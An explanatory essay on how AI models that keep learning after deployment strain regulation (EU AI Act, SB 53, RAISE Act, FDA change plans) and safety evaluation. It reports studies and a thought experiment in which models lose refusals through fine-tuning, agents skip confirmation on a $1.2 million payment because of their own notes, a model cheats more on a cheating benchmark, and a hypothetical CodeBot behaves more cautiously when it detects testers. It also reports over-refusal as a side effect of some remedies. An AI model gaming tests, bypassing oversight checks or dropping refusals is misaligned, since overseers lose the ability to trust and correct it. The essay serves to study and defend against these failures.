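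If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must complete a full assessment and the new report before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office a new report at least every six months, with a few exemptions. OpenAI's six-monthly check, described above, comes from this rule.

None of this would stop a loop like Cursor's as long as each update left the safety case valid. But many small updates could together undermine it. The code partly addresses this by requiring lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points the developer can set by time or amount of training. How soon the developer noticed a gradual change would depend on the trigger points it chose.

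The code also covers some changes that don't alter the weights, since access to new tools can trigger an update. This matters for agents that learn through notes and skill files. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Google's Big Sleep, an agent that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. A rule covering only changes to the weights would not have applied to this improvement.

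A company that modifies somebody else's model can become its legal provider as well. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose the freight company trains an adapter on 3 million tokens, using a model with 100 billion parameters. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives

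6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly 2 million times what the freight company used. A company that retrained another developer's model every few hours might eventually reach the threshold if regulators added its updates together.

### High-risk systems that continue to learn

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas, and these rules explicitly mention continued learning. An assistant that formats dates isn't high-risk. But if the freight company used AI to assign routes based on each driver's past behavior, that system probably would be, because the Act lists this way of allocating work as a high-risk use.

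The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment.

If a system keeps learning, the Act makes an exception for changes its provider planned in advance. The provider describes these changes in the technical documentation, along with how it will keep the system compliant. The route system's provider might write that it will retrain the system every week on the past year's deliveries, keep the error in predicted journey times within a stated limit, and not start using new kinds of personal data. Weekly retraining within those limits wouldn't count as a substantial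 modification, but adding drivers' health records would fall outside the plan.

The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. If the system gives reliable drivers the easy routes, they will arrive on time more often and look even more reliable in next week's training data. This requirement is useful for any system that learns from the results of its own decisions.

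For most of the listed uses, including employment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the limits in these plans before the system goes on sale. Authorities can inspect the documents later. Some products, however, already need an outside body's approval under other safety laws.

Nobody yet knows how well the exception will work. The digital omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until then, providers are not legally required to write such a plan, and regulators have no cases to learn from when judging how specific it should be.

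### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties fall on large developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million, as the National Law Review explains. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report.

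The section doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets and applies its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, that test.

A duty to follow one's own published framework is weaker than a fixed legal threshold but stronger than a voluntary policy. A large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, and it breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. If its framework promised a report whenever a model's score on a hacking test rose by five points, it couldn't quietly ignore the promise. But it could raise the threshold to ten points if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It could also choose a criterion that a slowly changing model would rarely meet, such as one that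 compares each version only with the one before.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now works in much the same way. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies the amending bill as S8828. S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same trigger for a new report and also leaves the developer to define that trigger.

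New York's law is slightly more demanding in places. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires only a description of their approach. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York the state office has to agree to it. The summaries are due on a schedule, so they don't depend on anyone deciding that a model has changed.

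The RAISE Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a model that keeps learning could become a frontier model while people are using it. If a developer started with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 10²³ on each daily update, the model would pass the threshold after 200 days. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models aren't frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. A bank or freight company therefore doesn't take on duties under the Act just because its agent accumulates lessons.

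Under the Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception is easy to apply to a frozen model, but harder to apply in a training loop where every release also collects data for the next update. A developer that gave an experimental checkpoint to 5% of its users in an A/B test might argue that the main purpose was evaluation. That argument looks weak if those users are paying customers doing ordinary work, but the text doesn't rule it out.

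The same approach is spreading. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required a transparency report for a "new or substantially modified" model, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If California lets developers define "substantially modified" loosely, other governments may adopt the same definition.

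### What would count as a release under the MONITOR Act?

A late or incomplete transparency report doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. The proposed MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on independent organizations to test the models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

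The bill is far from becoming law. It has only just been introduced, and Hashim describes a rival, the SAFE AI Act, as the only bipartisan bill among the three main federal ones. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will control Congress by then, which should help.

A similar approval system already exists informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, at the government's request, first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then released it widely after the Trump administration agreed in July. Waiting for approval is manageable when a developer releases a major model every few months, but if a model updates every day, there is no obvious point at which the developer should pause.

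Suppose the law treated every changed set of weights as a release, and each review took 30 days. A developer with a training loop like Cursor's couldn't keep training during a review, because the loop needs users' reactions to the latest version. The developer could make only about 12 updates a year, so the loop would become an ordinary release cycle.

If only a new product name counted as a release instead, a developer could get approval for a model once and then change it indefinitely under the same name. This would put Anthropic at a disadvantage because it has promised to keep one set of weights for each name. Each of its updates would need approval, while a less careful competitor's would not.

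A middle course would require approval when a model differs substantially from the last version the regulator approved. That would catch small changes once they added up to a substantial one, but someone would still have to define "substantially".

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would let the government require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such limits suit a system that never stops changing, since they apply between releases as well as at them. But they require a reliable measure of capability, and most of the Act's provisions would start only after 18 months.

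### How medical-device makers get changes approved in advance

A regulator could also approve the process of updating instead of each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this with medical software. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to authorize predetermined change control plans, which let the maker of a device carry out specified changes later without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

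- a description of the changes the maker intends to make,
- a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results an update must achieve before release,
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

The maker can't release an update under the plan if the update fails its tests, and it has to apply again for any significant change the plan doesn't include. The guidance also allows updates that install automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, so in principle it could accommodate a device that adapts to each customer. In practice, a plan usually leads to a series of tested, frozen versions, and the device does not rewrite itself during use.

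An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020 with such a plan. The software shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to image the heart, and indicates when the picture is good enough. In a study published the following year, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Experts judged the images good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle in 98.8% of the patients and the right ventricle in 92.5%.

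The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The maker has to state how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and give the measures, pass marks and methods for testing smaller changes. In a hypothetical case, the maker might plan to add images from heavier patients to the training data, and accept the new version only if at least 98% of its scans in a fixed set of patients were usable. Cardiologists can check whether the scans are usable, and last year's test remains relevant because the device's purpose stays the same.

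### Why a general-purpose model is harder to bound

The RAISE Act covers a model only if its developer designed it for "generality of output" and it can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The generality that brings a model under the Act also means it lacks the narrow purpose that makes an FDA plan possible. An update that improves a model's work on customs forms could also change how it gives medical advice or writes code, and no list of tests covers everything people use it for.

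Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a mathematical version of a change control plan, which makes the problem more precise. Their method looks for a region T around a model's present weights in which every possible set of weights θ′ satisfies

average of φ(θ′) ≤ δ.

φ measures how badly the model does on some requirement, such as its error rate on an earlier task, and δ is the highest acceptable average of φ. The developer can then train on any data. If an update would take the weights outside the safe region T, the program moves them to the nearest point inside. For a model with a single weight and a safe region from 0.2 to 0.8, an update to 0.95 would become 0.8.

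This is a stronger guarantee than testing each new version, because it holds before anyone knows what the next update will be. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting hate speech and adapting a model to several languages. They report that it prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without a guarantee.

But the requirement φ has to be a number that a program can calculate from examples. That is easy for "still recognizes a seven" but hard for "won't help anyone build a biological weapon, however they phrase the request", because people seeking that help will look for wording that the examples leave out. The guarantee covers average performance on data like the developer's sample, and an attacker needs only one exception. Each additional requirement can also shrink the safe region, since the weights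 have to satisfy all of them at once. With enough requirements, the region might contain little more than the present weights, and the model would be safe only because it had almost stopped learning.

A plan for a general-purpose model could still set some limits that a regulator could check. The developer could state which customers' data it will use, cap the amount of training between full assessments, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the model refused too few dangerous requests. These commitments would limit how the developer changes the model but do much less to limit what the model becomes able to do, whereas the maker of an ultrasound guide can promise limits on both.

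## Which safety practices would need replacing, and how soon

A developer that can't promise what abilities its model will gain has to keep checking the model as it changes. But developers built most of their current checks for models that stay the same. Where the system stores what it learns determines which checks would stop working. Some checks already work less well for agents that learn only by writing notes.

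### CodeBot, a thought experiment without an attacker

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

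Over six months, CodeBot gains more dangerous knowledge from users who are security researchers and have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. It learns from those conversations as it does from any others. Nobody meant to teach it to exploit flaws, but the original test of its hacking ability is now out of date.

CodeBot's refusals also weaken. When it turns down a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. Suppose 95 of every 100 are honest and CodeBot gives in to all 100. They are all satisfied, including the five who wanted to attack somebody. If training rewards user satisfaction, it rewards giving in every time, because the harm happens elsewhere and doesn't affect the reward.

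CodeBot might even learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from testers, and answer them more cautiously than other questions. Retesting it would then make it look safer than it is.

Researchers have tested the thought experiment's central premise, that ordinary training can wear away a model's refusals. But a thought experiment can't show how fast any of this would happen.

### How much safety does further training remove?

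In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave each of three small open models (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B) safety training on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests to refuse, and half were harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. They then trained adapters for three ordinary tasks: solving maths problems, judging film reviews and writing code. In a second version, they replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful requests and answers. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that LLaMA2-7B answered harmfully afterwards.

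| Task | Harmless data | Harmless data, with remedy | 10% harmful data | 10% harmful data, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 78.3% | 5.9% |
| Code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 86.9% | 1.7% |

Training on nothing but maths problems produced a model that complied with two-thirds of harmful requests. Training on film reviews did much less damage, perhaps because the model only has to give a one-word verdict on a review, while maths and code train it to write out a full answer. Screening the data for harmful content wouldn't have flagged the maths problems, because they contained none.

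The most reliable remedy was Dark Experience Replay (DER), a version of mixing old training material with new. Before the new training starts, the developer saves a few hundred harmful requests, along with the scores z that the safe model gives to each possible next token of a refusal. Training then minimizes

L = L_task + λ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²,

where f_θ(x) stands for the current model's scores on a saved request x, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. If the new lessons push the model towards answering harmful requests, the second term grows and pushes back. After harmless maths training with DER, the model solved 22.0% of test problems instead of 24.8%. It also became overcautious. After the partly harmful maths training, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% without the remedy.

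Continual learning would involve many rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Without measures to preserve safety, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before. The size of the increase depended on the order, especially on which task came last. A developer therefore can't test each round of training separately and add up the results.

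Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of using saved safety examples. On Mistral, training on prewritten refusals cut harmful compliance by 51 percentage points relative to the original model, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53 points. Training to match the original model's output scores, as DER does, changed each rate by only about 5 points. This second method mostly preserves the model's existing behaviour, including its faults. Performance on the three tasks stayed similar when the researchers combined the methods, so a developer that measured only usefulness could miss a sharp rise in needless refusals.

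Larger models may be more resistant to accidental damage. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that brief self-updating without harmful training data weakened the safeguards of several small models but had little effect on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

None of these studies followed a leading commercial model through months of updates, and they mostly used example texts for training, while Cursor used users' reactions. The studies are good grounds for testing refusals after every update, but a poor guide to how quickly a leading model would stop refusing.

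### Harmless notes can weaken safety too

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats memory as a separate, easier case, because the weights stay the same and people can delete a harmful document. Deletion is easier, but an agent can become less safe even if its weights don't change.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from ordinary tasks on websites and then gave them harmful tasks. With the lessons loaded, GPT-4o carried out 50% of one set of harmful tasks, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23%, up from 17%. All seven models tested became less safe. Lengthening the instructions by the same amount of text had little effect, so the content of the lessons caused the change. The lessons described how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Adding records of past refusals reduced the harm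 but made agents refuse harmless tasks, much as safety examples did in retraining.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in newer models. In the main experiment, a user told an agent during a routine chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this and later faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of attempts and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

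The agents' notes often recorded a permission without its context. Suppose the freight company tells its agent not to ask before deleting old shipping labels, and the agent writes "do not ask for confirmation". If it follows the note exactly, it goes from taking no harmful actions to acting harmfully in every later task where it should have asked. Agents also applied permissions too broadly when working from full transcripts, though usually less often than when working from their own notes.

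Reading the notes would not reliably reveal the danger. An AI judge rated 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction, but those ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely. Using a better model wouldn't reliably prevent the problem either. After ten sessions of legitimately updating outdated software tests, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks in a benchmark built to detect cheating, up from 29% without memory. The rate for the weaker Sonnet 4.6 rose by only 4 percentage points, and the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in that experiment, hardly changed.

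Liang and colleagues designed these situations to expose the problem, and their software loaded the notes every time, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use. Clean memory can also improve safety, as it did slightly in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), where poisoned memory cut the safety score to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions. Testing an agent with an empty memory therefore gives weak evidence of how the same agent will behave after a year in the office.

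### The practices one by one

| Practice | Agent memory | Frequent shared updates | Separate weights for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Needs extending: test with full memories as well as empty ones | Needs extending: test every version automatically and some versions fully | Fails as a test of what each customer uses |
| Published model documentation | Needs extending: describe how memory affects behaviour | Needs extending: keep a dated record of changes | Fails for individual models, but can describe the base model and training method |
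| Outside audits | Needs extending: give auditors realistic memories | Needs extending: give auditors continuing access | Needs extending: audit the process and a random sample |
| Reproducing an incident | Needs extending: save the memory as it was at the time | Survives if the developer keeps every checkpoint | Needs extending: keep each customer's old weights |
| Withdrawing a bad version | Survives if the notes have a version history | Survives, but discards later lessons | Survives for one customer, but is slow if many models share a fault |
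| Monitoring tuned to known behaviour | Needs extending: check which notes the agent uses | Needs extending: compare with a fixed earlier version | Fails if one standard of normal behaviour has to fit everyone |

Testing agents with memory takes care, because their work changes over time as well as their memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. The number of violations, such as leaks of private information, rose as the agent worked, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

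To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at different stages and asked the same questions with each copy. The copies were read-only, so the agent couldn't learn from the test. They counted a violation against the memory only if the agent answered unsafely with it and safely without it, and the unsafe content came from a stored item. Violations tended to increase as memory grew. In one case, an assistant had summarized two employees' severance payments as "£15K–£25K" and later promised a third employee £20,000.

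The same comparison helps developers reproduce an incident. If the freight company's agent pays the wrong supplier, and both its notes and its weights have changed since January, the developer can repeat the request with the old and new weights, each with and without the notes. If the fault appears only when the notes are loaded, retraining the model would be the wrong fix. Each combination needs several runs because a model's answers vary by chance. The developer also needs the old notes, which may contain personal data that someone has since asked the developer to erase.

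Keeping old weights mainly requires storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so a developer that saved a copy every five hours would need about 3.5 petabytes a year. That is a lot, but manageable for a company that already runs data centres.

Outside auditors would have to spend more of their time on how a developer makes and checks its updates. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), already argues that tests provide evidence about one point in time and are insufficient without assurance about the organization behind them. With separate weights for each customer, auditors could test a random sample. If a share p of the models is unsafe, the chance that n tests miss all of them is

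(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of a supplier's models were unsafe, auditors would have to test 299 at random to have less than a 5% chance of missing every unsafe one. Even if all 299 passed, a supplier with 10,000 customers, each using its own model, could still have nearly 100 unsafe models in use.

Monitoring has a similar difficulty. One customer's agent may rightly make hundreds of payments a day, while the same activity would be alarming at another company. A supplier could set a separate standard for each customer, but if 1% of 10,000 customers triggered a false alarm each week, the supplier would have 100 false alarms to investigate weekly.

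### Do the proposed substitutes work?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses, including limits on how far a model may drift from the tested version, detailed logs of what it learned, and a separation between its fixed and changeable parts. It notes that none is fully developed. Simple versions of some are already in use.

**Limits on drift** are the least ready. A developer can easily measure how far the weights have moved, but a small movement can change behaviour a great deal. In the MIT experiment with GPT-6 Astra, editing a tiny fraction of a small model's weights sharply raised its mathematics score. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a safe region that limits behaviour directly, but they tested it only on small benchmarks. The guarantee also has a small probability of being wrong, because they estimate behaviour from a limited sample.

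Developers could also look inside the model to check that the mechanism behind its refusals is still intact. This could be faster than asking thousands of questions, but it isn't reliable yet. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked an internal pattern of activity that researchers associate with refusing. After training on safety examples, Llama-3-8B still refused most of the time when they removed the pattern. On Mistral, the method that changed the pattern more produced fewer harmful answers.

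*In-Cell Learning*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), begins from a different complaint. They argue that the main cost of updating a released model is "loss of certification", because every test report and outside approval refers to one exact file. Their method leaves that file unchanged by using the rounding in compressed models. If the file can store only 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for a certain weight, then 0.3 stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. Learning may move the working weight to 0.33, but rounding it gives 0.3 again, exactly as in the released file. For each weight, the rule is

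w = ŵ + M tanh(u),

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the room on the nearer side and u is what training adjusts. Since tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its interval. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model.

This makes withdrawal exact, but so does an ordinary adapter if the supplier keeps it separate from the base model. The method doesn't preserve the certificate in the sense that matters to a customer, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the original tests remain valid for the updated model. In their results, the rounded file still matched the release after one series of six lessons, but the model's score on a common-sense test had fallen by 13.7 points.

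**Automatic re-testing** is already in use. Cursor tested each Composer checkpoint before release. Re-testing works best alongside other safeguards. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of updates to embodied agents such as robots, automatic checks stopped six of eight faulty updates before activation. One of the two they missed raised the rate of abnormal behaviour by 0.04, just under the alarm level of 0.05. Trial runs alongside the old version, or monitoring after release, caught both. Together, the safeguards lowered the success rate by about 5.5 percentage points.

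The Oxford researchers worry that a model tested continuously would learn to pass the tests. A developer can largely avoid this by testing a copy that doesn't learn and keeping the results out of the training data. Gaps between tests are a harder problem, because a model can become unsafe suddenly between them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety stayed steady as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60.

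**Logs of what a system learned** exist for skill files like Warp's, where each change has an author, a date and a reason, but users can't see all of ChatGPT's memory. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends incident records that identify the note, document, tool output or model update that came before a harmful decision, and it recommends that developers be able to restore notes and weights separately. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated summarizing gradually distorts a note, so the log should include the original conversation. A log for weights can identify the batch of data behind an update, but seldom the example that caused the harm.

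**Separating fixed from changeable parts** looks the most promising in the near term. OpenAI's dots already have a separate check before they act. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the model doing the work stays frozen while the safety system around it learns. That system includes written rules, permissions and a small second model that judges risky actions. Over 1,024 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4% with fixed safety parts to 14.0% with learning ones, and successful tasks rose from 43.8% to 76.1%. But in the benchmark, the system received feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been unsafe, and real incidents may take months to be discovered.

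### The case for letting systems learn

*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that freezing a model isn't a safer alternative to letting it learn, because the world around it changes. A frozen model either gets worse at its work or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. A model that can learn could also adapt to a new safety rule without full retraining.

Fast repair matters most for common faults. Suppose a model handles 100 million requests a day and makes the same dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000. If the repair has to wait ten weeks for the next release, the mistake happens 700,000 times. With a five-hour update cycle, it could happen about 2,000 times after developers find the cause. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of continual learning, because developers can often block a known fault with a filter without updating the model.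 A fast cycle could also spread a new fault just as quickly.

Memory makes repairs easier still. The freight company can find the line "do not ask for confirmation", delete it and test the agent again within minutes, while nobody can reliably remove one lesson from shared weights. The findings in *The Memory Trap* weaken this argument only partly, because people can't always recognize a dangerous note by reading it, but they can remove it once a test or an incident points to it. They would also have to find any later notes that the agent based on it.

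### What developers need first

Memory is the most urgent case, because ChatGPT, Claude and many business agents already have it. Their developers should test them with months of realistic notes, repeat the tests as real memories grow, and keep dated copies of those memories for investigating incidents. They should also store the most important permissions outside the agent's memory, so that a note cannot cancel the confirmation step for a large payment. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. In the meantime, a company can protect itself by writing the limits of a permission into the note, such as "no need to ask before deleting old shipping labels".

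Companies also now sell services that train adapters for customers. Before turning on each adapter, they should test whether the model still refuses harmful requests with it. If the results are poor, they should retrain the adapter with saved safety examples mixed into the training data. In the *Unforgotten Safety* experiments, 250 to 500 of these examples prevented most of the damage to safety.

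If frequent retraining spreads to the largest developers, they will need automatic tests of every version's refusals as well as its abilities, an archive of checkpoints, a running public record of changes and continuing access for auditors. They will need these by the time new versions arrive faster than they can fully assess them, which may be soon. Anthropic replaced Opus 5 in less than ten weeks, and OpenAI's extra cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra took several weeks. Forecasts for AI that learns a job as well as a person extend into the 2030s, but frequent retraining doesn't require such AI. Cursor was already retraining every few hours in March 2026. It would make sense to build the automatic tests while developers can still fully assess each major release, so that they can check how often the results differ.

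Replacing safety practices is least urgent for models whose weights keep learning separately for each customer, even though such models would disrupt the most practices. No leading developer has announced a service that works this way. If 10,000 customers each had a weekly update, the supplier would produce 520,000 versions a year, far too many for human experts to examine. The supplier would therefore need limits on behaviour that hold for versions nobody has tested, and researchers can currently provide such limits only for small models and narrow requirements. Until that changes, a supplier can train each customer's adapter in batches, test it and freeze it until the next batch.
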